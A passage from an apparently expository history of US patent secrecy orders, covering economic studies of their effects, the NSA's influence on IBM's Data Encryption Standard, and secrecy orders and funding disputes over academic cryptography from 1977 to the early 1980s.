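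The same problem is more serious in Gross's second test, which measured whether an owner patented in any field. For owners whose pre-war patents had all been in one field, the chance of patenting fell by 61 points in 1946–50 and 85 points in 1951–55. But there were only 87 such owners, and their chance of patenting was already down by 52 points in 1935–39, before anyone had received an order. That pre-war decline is statistically significant when owners are sorted into bands. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of secrecy on these specialists from a decline that had begun earlier. The result for all owners without a contract is more reliable, because their pre-war figures show no such fall.

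A delayed patent doesn't necessarily mean a delayed product, so Gross also looked for signs of delayed sales. He took 572 chemical word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945 and searched for them in five product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont. The 1944 catalogue contains 50 of the 527 stems from open patents and none of the 45 from secret patents. The 1946 catalogue contains 59 of the open stems and one of the secret ones. By the 1955 catalogue the gap had nearly closed, with 81 of the 527 open stems and 6 of the 45 secret ones.

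This is the expected result if secrecy kept compounds off the market, but it depends on very few words. Even at the rate for open patents, only about four of the 45 stems would have appeared in 1944. Most of the difference also comes from words in other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have had fewer outside inventions to license or resell. When Gross allowed for one-letter scanning errors, the difference persisted for whole words but faded for stems. The catalogues are suggestive, but they cover only one firm and are much weaker evidence than the patent records.

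### Inventions that came later

Gross traced later work through patent citations, which are references to earlier related inventions. Patent examiners supplied nearly all citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions are close in content but does not prove that the second inventor had read about the first.

The reviewers picked out important inventions, so a direct comparison of secret and open patents would misleadingly suggest that secrecy made inventions more influential. The average patent in Gross's sample received 4.6 citations. Patents that the reviewers examined received 0.9 more than others of the same class and year, and those they ordered kept secret received a further 1.6.

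Gross avoided the problem by comparing long secrecy with short secrecy. Among patents whose owners had no OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents from the same year and class that reviewers had examined and released. Those filed in 1945, which were secret only briefly, were 6.4 points more likely to be cited than their counterparts. The 13-point difference is statistically strong, and it is large given that 86 per cent of patents were cited at least once. Relative to their contemporaries, the 1945 group also received about 1.8 times as many total citations as the 1940 group. Contractors' patents show no such pattern, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

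This method fails if reviewers became more selective during the war, because the 1945 patents would then have been better inventions to begin with. Gross found little sign of that. Reviewers sealed a growing share of the applications under review, from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945, which suggests looser standards if anything. He also checked how often owners cited their own earlier patents, since a secrecy order does not hide an invention from its owner, and found no significant trend, unlike in citations by others. Only 11 per cent of patents received any citation from their owner, so this check could easily miss a modest effect.

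The lost citations cluster in a short period. Secret patents filed in 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than 1940 filings to be cited by patents filed three years later, and 19 points more likely to be cited by patents filed four years later. From the fifth year on, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, with other inventors eventually taking up the ideas but starting late.

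The damage is harder to see across whole technologies. The classes with the highest secrecy rates grew quickly before, during and after the war, except for a dip between 1946 and 1948 that demobilisation could explain equally well. Rivals may have done some of the work that individual firms gave up, but Gross had no clean comparison to test this.

### Whether the secrets held

The orders were meant to keep technology from the enemy, so the harm they did has to be weighed against how well they did that. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 of them came from the titles of secret patents, including "radar", "penicillin" and "fission". He then tracked all of the words in the full text of open patents and in the books that Google had scanned.

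Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed the same trend in the scanned books as that of other new words. Words from secret patents then became much more common and stayed so. Their use rose by about 0.4 occurrences per million words more than that of other new words, a large change given that the average for all the words over the period was 0.2. Words from applications that reviewers had examined and released did not show this increase.

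Gross concludes that the policy seems to have worked. The evidence fits that view, but the orders were not the only barrier. The government also classified its own research, and writing about radar would have surged at the end of the war even if no patent had been sealed. The test also relies on scanned books, which would not show whether German or Japanese engineers had worked out the same ideas independently or obtained them through spies.

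### Orders in peacetime

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied the same question under the 1951 Act. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under secrecy orders. Among those with American owners, the orders had lasted 4.1 years on average, most commonly about one year, and in one case 23 years. These lifted orders also give a glimpse of what the yearly counts conceal. Radar and explosives are prominent, as one might expect, but so are coating processes, ceramics and a broad class for materials.

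Later inventors cannot cite an invention that is secret, so de Rassenfosse and his colleagues looked at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. Suppose an engineer patents an antenna in 1980 and another engineer improves it in 1988. If the improvement is published, others can build on both inventions, and some of their patents will cite the 1980 one. If the improvement becomes secret, others cannot build on it, and the 1980 patent may collect fewer citations as a result.

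The comparison first pairs each secret patent with open patents from the same technical class and year, handled by examiners who had also handled at least one secret one. It then pairs the older patents cited by each group. These had to match in class, year and whether the owner was American, and they had to have received exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so that both looked equally promising when the order was issued. The main analysis covers orders longer than three years and compares 505 older patents cited by secret patents with 1,244 cited by open ones.

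While the order was in force, a patent behind a secret invention received 1.35 fewer citations than its counterpart in the open group. de Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a loss of 41 per cent, dividing it by the average for both groups together, 3.31. Measured against the open group's average of 3.72, the loss is 36 per cent. A statistical model designed for counts gives 29 per cent. They also counted later patents with similar text, whether or not these cited the older one, and found a loss of about 24 per cent with a loose definition of similarity and 53 per cent with a strict one. Every method shows a loss, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

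The loss continued after the orders ended. The shortfall was 45 per cent when counted up to five years after the secret patent was published. That figure is cumulative, so the secrecy years could in principle account for it, but there was also a gap in the five years after publication, when the patents behind open inventions received an average of about 2.5 further citations and those behind secret inventions about 1.3. In Gross's study, the gap faded after a few years. The peacetime study ends too soon to show whether its gap did too.

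Secrecy seems to have mattered most to people far from the inventor. Owners more than 1,000 kilometres away cited the affected patents about a third less often than average, while the drop among owners within 100 kilometres was small and could be due to chance. Engineers near an inventor may share his problems and background knowledge, while distant ones depend more on what he publishes.

As in the wartime study, the main doubt is about selection, because a patent that leads to a secret invention may belong to an unusual family. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues tested this with orders that had lasted less than a year. At the time, the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, typically after about 23 months, so these orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. They found no loss, as they had predicted. They also ran a comparison in which the secret and open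 inventions had to share at least one cited ancestor, and the estimated loss rose to 50 per cent.

These checks do not rule out one alternative explanation. In peacetime, agencies choose how long an order lasts, and they often end one because somebody else has published the idea. Orders will therefore tend to be short where outside inventors are active and long where few people are working on the problem. A study limited to orders of more than three years could then find few later inventions even if secrecy had discouraged none. The test with short orders would have given the same result in that case, so it cannot rule this out. This problem affects Gross's study much less, because most of the wartime orders ended on a single date, whether or not anyone else was working on the same problem.

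### Less invention or less patenting

A firm that has had an application sealed may file fewer patents afterwards without inventing less, because it may keep new ideas as trade secrets. In August 1945, several officials warned that a peacetime programme would lead inventors to keep their work secret. Trade associations made similar objections to the "economic security" proposal of 2012.

Gross thinks that invention itself fell. He relies on earlier research suggesting that large firms are the quickest to switch from patents to trade secrets. If such switching explained his results, large firms should have reacted most, but small firms did. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and it depends on the estimates for small owners, which call for the most caution. He acknowledges that patent data alone cannot settle the question.

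The peacetime study has better evidence, because most of the inventors who failed to cite the older patents were not under secrecy orders. Firms with Defense Department research contracts knew the risk of an order and had the most reason to stop filing, yet their citations fell less (by 0.60, against an average of 2.20) than those of other firms (by 0.90, against an average of 1.26). Citations also fell in technical classes where no patent had received an order. Most of these inventors had probably never encountered the secrecy programme, so it is unlikely that they were all hiding their work from it. A simpler explanation is that they did not know about the secret invention and so did not build on it.

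Both studies offer evidence that secrecy orders deprive outsiders of knowledge they could have built on. Only Gross offers evidence that the orders may also lead the inventors who receive them to leave the field or stop telling the government about their work. This second effect bears more directly on whether people will keep disclosing inventions, but Gross's data come from a war.

Firms probably reacted more strongly during the war than they would now. When officials sealed more than half of a year's applications in a field, a firm could expect its next one to be sealed too. Today's average rate is about two hundred times lower, and most inventors who receive one order have little reason to expect another. A rational firm would therefore change its plans far less, except in the few fields where orders are still common. The government does not publish rates by field. The loss to outsiders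 should depend less on the number of orders, since each sealed invention is missing from the record regardless of how many others are sealed. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues found no difference between Cold War orders and later ones. They caution that their results concern forced secrecy and may not apply to inventors who choose to stay silent.

Both studies also depend on orders that ended, because a patent can be issued and counted only after that. The peacetime orders in the sample lasted about four years on average, but if orders keep ending at recent rates, most of those now in force will last far longer. About a quarter of the wartime applications that Gross identified had not become patents by 1979, because their owners had abandoned them or the government still kept them secret. Two, both on cryptography, did not become patents until 2000.

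## IBM, the National Security Agency and the Data Encryption Standard

In October 1973 the patent office placed a secrecy order on a cipher that Horst Feistel had invented at IBM, then lifted the order four weeks later. A descendant of that cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government issued in 1977 to protect its own unclassified data. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes DES as the best-known and most widely used civilian cipher of its time. Between the order and the standard, the National Security Agency (NSA) helped IBM revise the design. The patent office's yearly counts would show only one order issued and one rescinded, although the NSA's lasting influence came from its talks with IBM.

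### A public method and a secret key

DES is a block cipher, meaning it scrambles data in fixed-size blocks, in this case of 64 bits (a bit is a 0 or 1). The user supplies a 56-bit key, and the same key turns the scrambled block back into the original. Anyone may know the method, because only the key has to stay secret. An attacker with no better method can try every key until readable text appears. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of this brute-force attack.

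Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the cipher splits each block into two halves and mixes them in sixteen rounds. In each round, it combines one half with some bits of the key, looks up the result in eight small tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to change the other half. Each S-box takes in six bits and gives out four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that simple algebra cannot undo, so its security depends heavily on the numbers in them. A designer who chose those numbers badly, by accident or on purpose, could leave a shortcut for breaking the cipher that outsiders might never notice.

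### Two calls for a cipher

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the Commerce Department, set computer standards for federal agencies, but the government's cipher experts worked at the NSA. The two agencies met to discuss an encryption standard in February 1973, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), an account written for Congress. NBS published a call for ciphers on 15 May 1973, and by December the NSA had reported that none of the submissions was suitable. NBS published a second call on 27 August 1974. This time IBM responded, and in October the NSA reported that one submission was acceptable.

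NBS published the cipher for comment in March 1975 and received 29 responses, eight of which argued that it was not secure enough. NBS left the cipher unchanged and issued it as a standard in January 1977.

The fullest account of the NSA's side is Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, a top-secret history he wrote for the agency in the 1990s. The National Security Archive published a copy with many passages redacted in *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008). According to Johnson, the NSA had agreed to evaluate the submissions and to design a cipher itself if none was good enough. When the first call failed, it started work on one. Then Howard Rosenblum, the NSA's deputy director for research, learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting Feistel's earlier cipher, Lucifer, for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security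 clearance and worked with him on the new version, which became the winning entry in the competition the agency was judging.

Officials inside the NSA disagreed about whether to take part. A good commercial cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale, which was a reason to give Americans better protection. Those in favour won, and the debate turned to how to limit the damage. One influential standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave the codebreakers with fewer to deal with. According to Johnson, officials also wondered whether the standard could resist everything short of a massive brute-force attack but still be breakable by someone with very expensive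 equipment.

### The order on Feistel's patent

IBM filed Feistel's patent application on 30 June 1971. Alan Konheim, Feistel's manager at IBM, thinks the word "cipher" in the title caught the NSA's attention. According to Konheim's *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, the patent office issued the secrecy order on 17 October 1973 and lifted it on 14 November. His lecture slides, *Creativity in Computer Science*, give the same dates but are hardly an independent source. The patent, *Block cipher cryptographic system* (Feistel, 1974), is dated 19 March 1974, four months after the order ended.

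In the Office of Technology Assessment's milder 1987 account, the NSA reviewed IBM's ciphers during the patent process and "chose not to classify" them. That account does not mention the secrecy order. Both accounts can be right, since a secrecy order is not classification and this one soon ended.

The secrecy order came late, five months after Feistel had written about his ideas in *Scientific American* in May 1973. A British bank had also been using an IBM cash machine since 1972, as part of the project for which IBM was developing its ciphers. The timing was also odd because NBS, with the NSA's help, was asking industry for ciphers while the patent office was ordering IBM to keep one secret.

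Long after the event, Victor Siber, who worked as a patent attorney at IBM, suggested to Konheim that the government may have wanted the order for bargaining. This was a guess, and slow paperwork could also explain the order, since the application had been at the patent office for more than two years. The order did some lasting harm. Siber recalled that IBM withdrew several European patent applications when it arrived. As far as Konheim could find, IBM did not get them back when the order ended four weeks later.

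The NSA could also have learned about the cipher from the magazine, but IBM's filing started a conversation between them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the NSA reviewed the ciphers and then suggested that IBM modify one of them and submit it to NBS. The NSA could ask for changes because IBM was still working on the design. If the product had been finished, the agency could only have tried to restrict it.

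### The length of the key

Outside scientists noticed that the key was short, and some suspected that the NSA had forced IBM to weaken it. In late 1977, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate. They interviewed people at the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere and wrote a classified study. The committee published only a short version, the *Unclassified Summary* (1978). The *Unclassified Summary* concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. It added that IBM had made all the decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use.

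According to Johnson's history of the NSA, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56.

In both accounts, the agency argued for a shorter key. But the committee did not mention the figure of 48, and the word "sufficient" suggests that the NSA was thinking only about what users needed. Johnson places the request in a discussion of how to keep some kind of attack possible. He is more convincing on this point because he was writing for colleagues with security clearances and had no obvious reason to make the agency look worse. The senators may have known the same facts and left them out of a public document.

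Tuchman gave another explanation, telling Konheim by email that the limits of chip design had determined the key size. Space on a chip was certainly scarce, and Coppersmith gives this as the reason for the size of the S-boxes. The shortage might explain why IBM did not keep Lucifer's 128-bit key. It explains less well why IBM went from 64 bits to 56, unless it made the last eight bits easier to concede.

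In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), Stanford University cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine capable of searching every 56-bit key would cost $20 million. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. At 10¹² keys a second, the machine would try all of them in about 20 hours and find the right key in half that time on average.

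The table applies the same calculation to the key length the NSA wanted and the key length IBM started from. The fourth column uses the speed of a machine built in 1998 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which tested about 90 billion keys a second. The last column assumes that a machine's cost rises in proportion to its speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 10¹² keys a second | Full search on the 1998 machine | Cost of a 20-hour search machine at 1977 estimate |
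|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 minutes | 52 minutes | $78,000 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | 9.3 days | $20 million |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 214 days | 6.5 years | $5.1 billion |

Other experts thought the attack was much harder. At a workshop that NBS held in August 1976, its officials estimated that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key, although a serious attacker would have built special equipment. Most of the participants thought that such equipment would take 2 to 10 years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million machine that would do it in a day.

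The Electronic Frontier Foundation spent less than $250,000 on its machine, which found a DES key in 56 hours in July 1998 after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. This showed that brute force would work, but not that Diffie and Hellman were right about 1977. The machine's cost for each key tested per second was about a seventh of their estimate, even though chips had improved enormously in 21 years. Their estimate was probably too low for its time, even allowing for the extra expense of building a single machine. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had reported that most scientists it consulted thought DES was secure enough for at least 5 to 10 years, which now looks reasonable. The government kept reaffirming the standard for much longer, most recently in 1999, a year after the foundation's demonstration.

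A 48-bit key would have given users much less security. Even if Diffie and Hellman's price estimate was fifty times too low, a machine that could try every 48-bit key in 20 hours would have cost about $4 million in 1977, compared with $1 billion for one that could try every 56-bit key in the same time. The Soviet Union could easily have afforded the cheaper machine, and Soviet interception was one of the NSA's reasons for helping Americans encrypt their data. Protecting that data was part of the NSA's mission, and IBM may have served it better than the agency did by holding out for the extra eight bits.

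### What was in the tables

The S-boxes caused a different kind of suspicion, because outsiders could see how long the key was but not why IBM had chosen those particular tables. IBM had changed them on the NSA's advice, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and would not publish all its reasons.

NBS held a second workshop on 21 and 22 September 1976 to examine the mathematics, according to the Bureau's own report by Branstad, Gait and Katzke. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates it to September 1977. The participants concluded that the cipher was sound but objected that they could not assess it fully without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked the company not to discuss. In the same month as the workshop, Hellman and his colleagues reported several of the criteria, which they had worked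 out from the tables. They could tell that somebody had arranged the numbers with care, but not whether the pattern was a defence or a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that let its maker read the messages.

Coppersmith explained in 1994 that the design of DES included a defence against an attack the IBM team knew of by 1974. The team called it the "T attack", and others now call it differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had become known.

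The attack starts from pairs of messages and follows the difference between them. Suppose two short pieces of text are 1010 and 1000, which differ only in the third place. Combining them with a key flips the same places in both. If the key is 0110, they become 1100 and 1110, which still differ only in the third place. The attacker does not know the key but knows that it left the difference unchanged.

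The S-boxes make this harder, because the same input difference can lead to many different output differences. For any one input difference, the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two pairs. In a real S-box some are more common, and Coppersmith gives an example of one that occurs for eight pairs. An attacker can use this bias to predict how a difference will probably develop from round to round. He gets the target machine to encrypt a huge number of pairs with a difference he has chosen, and looks for a pair whose encrypted versions differ as he predicted. That pair gives him information about the key.

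IBM's team made the predictions unreliable. They let any given output difference occur for at most eight of the 32 pairs. They also required that two inputs differing in a single bit give outputs differing in at least two, and they wired the outputs so that a difference would spread to other S-boxes in the next round. These rules still left an attacker one promising pattern, which required three neighbouring S-boxes to produce no output difference in every second round. The designers arranged the tables to make this as unlikely as they could. The chance was 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234.

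The pattern must hold for twelve rounds, so an attacker has to be that lucky six times. The chance of this is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and Biham and Shamir estimated that the attack would need about that many chosen messages. A chip running at the speed Konheim gives for DES hardware would take about 81 years to encrypt them all. If the designers had left the chance at 1 in 50, fewer than 16 billion messages would have been enough, and the same chip could have encrypted them in about three days. With the tables that IBM chose, trying every key remained the more practical attack.

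### How long the secret lasted

Cryptographers outside IBM and the NSA found the method in stages. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened, eight-round version of DES in 1989 without explaining it, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL. Biham and Shamir described their version that July. It broke eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer and was faster than brute force against versions with up to 15 of the full cipher's 16 rounds. They later extended the attack to the full cipher by finding ways to bypass the first and last rounds.

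The secret therefore held for about 16 years. Others designed ciphers without knowing about the attack, and NTT proposed at least one that was vulnerable to it. An agency that breaks foreign codes would count that as a success, but anyone who relied on such a cipher was less secure than they believed.

Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes, so he had a personal interest in this history, and he admits to strong opinions about DES. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, note that he told them of IBM's early knowledge only shortly before their book went to the publisher. The S-boxes themselves support his claim. They have been public since 1975, and anyone can measure how well they resist differential cryptanalysis. Designers who had never heard of the attack would have been very unlikely to choose tables so well suited to defeating it.

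The S-box tables cannot show who deserves the credit. Coppersmith credits the IBM team. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and according to Johnson's NSA history, the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen them. IBM may have found the attack independently and then learned that the agency already knew of it, but none of these accounts establishes the order of events.

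The designers protected the cipher less well against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s and that needed less text than differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith recalls that the team used one criterion that helped against it, but not the stronger one that would have helped most. Either the NSA did not know of Matsui's method in 1974 or it chose not to tell IBM, and the public evidence is consistent with both.

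### Strengthened and weakened

Critics feared a trapdoor in the S-boxes, but nobody has publicly shown that one exists, and the best-understood feature of the S-boxes turned out to protect users. The NSA's request for a 48-bit key is harder to defend, because an agency that wanted only to protect American data would have had little reason to ask for a key so short.

The evidence is consistent with the NSA wanting a cipher that resisted mathematical shortcuts but remained open to brute-force attack. A good mathematician in any country could discover a shortcut, as Biham and Shamir later did in Israel, but a brute-force attack required money and chip factories, and the United States had more of both than its rivals. A cipher with no shortcuts and a moderately short key would therefore favour the richest codebreaker. Johnson's account supports this interpretation, although he reports the idea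 as a question that officials debated and does not describe a formal decision. It is not publicly known whether the NSA ever built a machine to search DES keys.

The committee's finding that the NSA "did not tamper" is correct in a narrow sense, because IBM designed the cipher and agreed to the changes. But the finding gives a poor idea of how much the agency influenced the result.

The short key was at least a visible weakness. Scientists could calculate the cost of an attack and debate it in public, and cautious users could fix the problem by encrypting three times with two keys, as Coppersmith says some installations did. Users would not have known to repair a hidden flaw.

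### What IBM gained and gave up

IBM gained a federal standard based on its own design. The NSA tested the cipher, certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness, and recommended the cipher to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. No other company could offer customers such an endorsement of its own work. Siber told Konheim that it was in IBM's interest for DES to become the standard.

By the end of 1977 IBM had spent some $6 million to $10 million, according to one estimate cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, while the NSA had spent about $460,000. IBM did not make its money back by charging for the cipher, because it let anyone in the United States use three of its patents for DES royalty-free. It could profit from selling secure equipment to banks, but so could its competitors, and about 20 companies had produced DES devices by January 1987.

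IBM's concessions included eight bits of key length, its European patent applications and the credit for discovering differential cryptanalysis, which went to others. Perhaps most awkwardly, its reputation suffered. IBM could have answered the charge that its tables contained a trapdoor by explaining their purpose, but it had agreed to keep that secret. Coppersmith published an explanation 17 years after DES became a standard.

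The law played a small part. The secrecy order lasted 28 days, and no statute required IBM to shorten its key or hide its reasons. The standard applied only to federal agencies, so banks were free to use other ciphers. IBM could have refused the NSA's requests, but it might then have lost the standard, because the agency was also advising NBS on which cipher to accept. The government also had some control over exports. Once IBM agreed, the NSA did not need to persuade each bank and equipment maker separately, because they had commercial reasons to adopt the government-approved cipher.

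The NSA's approach worked because the agency had something IBM wanted. It had much less to offer university researchers, who wanted to publish, and from 1977 some of them faced warnings and secrecy orders instead.

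## Secrecy orders and voluntary review in academic cryptography, 1977 to 1987

In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman, the Stanford critics of DES, described how two strangers could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. With a cipher such as DES, someone has to deliver the key safely beforehand. Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person has two keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

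Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon found a practical method, known as RSA after their initials. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to a published power, here 3, to get 64, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private power, here 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private power. Finding the primes takes only a moment with 33, but the MIT group proposed primes of 100 digits or more.

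James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had already worked out these methods between 1970 and 1974 at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and the British government kept the work secret until 1997. According to Johnson's history of the NSA, the agency still regarded the RSA technique as secret when the MIT group published it. The NSA had seen Rivest's application for the research grant beforehand, but its reviewers returned it without comment because the wording was so general. Rivest had described his research before he knew what he would find, so nobody could have recognised the danger from the application.

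### The Meyer letter

In early July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from a member, J. A. Meyer of Bethesda, Maryland. Meyer warned that some speakers at a forthcoming symposium, and possibly the institute itself, might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act (Unger, 1977, *Privacy, cryptography and free research*). Export rules treated cryptographic equipment and related technical data as munitions, and he argued that many of the papers needed government approval before publication. He suggested that researchers apply to the State Department, whose munitions office routinely referred such cases to the NSA, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, a magazine article from about 1980.

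Meyer wrote the letter on plain paper and gave only his home address. Deborah Shapley, a reporter for *Science*, discovered that he worked for the NSA and suggested that the agency was threatening scientists in a way it could later deny. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson supports that finding in his history but adds that Meyer had been urging the same use of the export rules inside the agency, where officials were discussing it along with several other ideas.

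Hellman consulted Stanford's general counsel, John Schwartz. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls that the penalty was "something like five years in jail", though Reason gives it as two years and a $100,000 fine. The IEEE went ahead with the session, which an article at Stanford CIS places at Cornell University on 10 October 1977. The article names Hellman's students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle as members of the group whose work was on the programme. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action.

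No paper was dropped from the programme because of the letter, but the letter made the speakers think about who would defend them in court. A student at a less supportive university might have withdrawn.

### Two secrecy orders in April 1978

George Davida, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a stream cipher, which turns a short key into a long run of random-looking digits and combines them with the message. Generators of such digits were on the NSA's part of the patent office's category list, so his application was an obvious candidate for the agency to see. An affiliated foundation filed it in October 1977, and the secrecy order came six months later. According to Wallerstein, the patent office gave no reason or end date and did not indicate how to appeal.

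The order that Howard Bremer enclosed in his letter of July 1978 has the applicant's name removed, but it is evidently Davida's. The foundation did not pursue a formal petition. Bremer wrote that the university's administration took other steps and that the officials who had asked for the order reconsidered, which contradicts the usual story that an appeal ended it. They lifted the order in June 1978, which fits the publication of Science News' *Secrecy Order Lifted* (1978) on 1 July. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, had protested publicly. He also wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had paid for the research, that the government should have to prove why a secrecy order was necessary.

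The second order went to Carl Nicolai, William Raike, David Miller and Carl Quale, who had invented the voice scrambler that had interested the NSA. They had no university to support them. They had built the device after work in a Seattle garage, starting from a 1960 magazine article about hiding a radio signal in random-looking waves. They called it the Phasorphone and planned to sell it to users of citizens' band and marine radio for about $200, while comparable devices cost several thousand dollars. The low price was probably what worried the NSA, since many more people could have afforded secure speech.

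Their order also came in April 1978, six months after they filed. According to Reason, it used the phrase "might be detrimental to the national security", as did the order in Bremer's letter. That test was enough for Davided's device, because the NSF grant gave the government rights in it, but the Phasorphone, in which the government had no rights, required the stricter "would be". The NSA's general counsel, Daniel Silver, later used "would be" in a letter to the inventors, so the wording on the form may just have been careless. He told them that the reasons for the order were classified.

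The inventors had trouble finding out which agency had asked for the secrecy order. The patent office told them it was the Army. They hired a consultant in Washington, Peter Olwell, and needed a permit to explain the invention to him. Olwell later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA had asked for the order.

Officials inside the NSA had disagreed too, according to "NSA Comes Out of the Closet", an article in the agency's internal journal that a reader quoted under a blog post by Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. The directorates responsible for research and for protecting American communications opposed a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, who had found IBM's cipher for the agency, argued that Nicolai had used well-known techniques in a clever way and that it was "too late to try to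 close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted an order. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security".

The article was written for colleagues and does not flatter Inman, which makes the passage credible, but it dates from 1996. Patti's *Clarification* (2021) corrected an early guess of about 1983. Johnson cites the article throughout his account of the controversy, so the two NSA histories are not independent. The person who requested the article under the Freedom of Information Act waited more than eleven years for it.

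The inventors' lawyers wrote letters for months, and Senator Warren Magnuson wrote to the NSA in June, but neither effort succeeded. The inventors then took their story to Shapley, who published it in *Science* on 8 September, and the Associated Press also reported it. Magnuson then wrote to the Secretary of Commerce to ask for a hearing. On 11 October 1978 the government rescinded the order, and the NSA explained that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived".

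By then the inventors had only nine days left to file abroad and keep the benefit of their American filing date. They could afford to file only in Canada. Developing the Phasorphone had cost them $33,000, and lawyers' fees had come to another $30,000 by the time Reason's article appeared. The American patent was issued in February 1980.

Their next product, introduced in 1979 at $299, was Cryptext, a pocket-sized encryption device for home computers. This time they did not apply for a patent. They removed the identifying numbers from the components and embedded the components in epoxy so that taking a unit apart would reveal little. A study of patents alone would have missed that the four kept inventing. The order may not have been their only reason for not filing, since a patent took about two and a half years and electronic products became outdated quickly. They still faced government controls,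 because in January 1980 the State Department wrote to say that they needed a licence to export the device.

### Who pays for the research

University cryptographers also depended on federal grants, and from 1975 there was a dispute over whether the NSA could influence those grants. That year a grantee of the National Science Foundation asked whether only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Two NSA officials visited the foundation in the spring of 1977, in April according to Johnson and in May according to Wallerstein. The foundation agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, but it would not accept a recommendation to reject one unless the NSA explained why.

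In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and the NSA proposed that both men seek its funding instead. The offer carried the same legal risk as the contracts the agency had offered the scrambler's inventors, because the NSA, unlike the NSF, could classify work it paid for.

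The NSF funded both researchers itself but added conditions. Adleman's award, approved on 9 December 1980, required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to the same clause. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it considered a formal duty unnecessary. After negotiation over the wording, Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

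The NSA later set up its own programme of unclassified research grants, which made its first award in fiscal 1982. Hellman was among the first to apply. The agency now had something to offer researchers, as it had with IBM. In the same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology. The panel also recommended limits on contract clauses that controlled scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

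### Inman changes his approach

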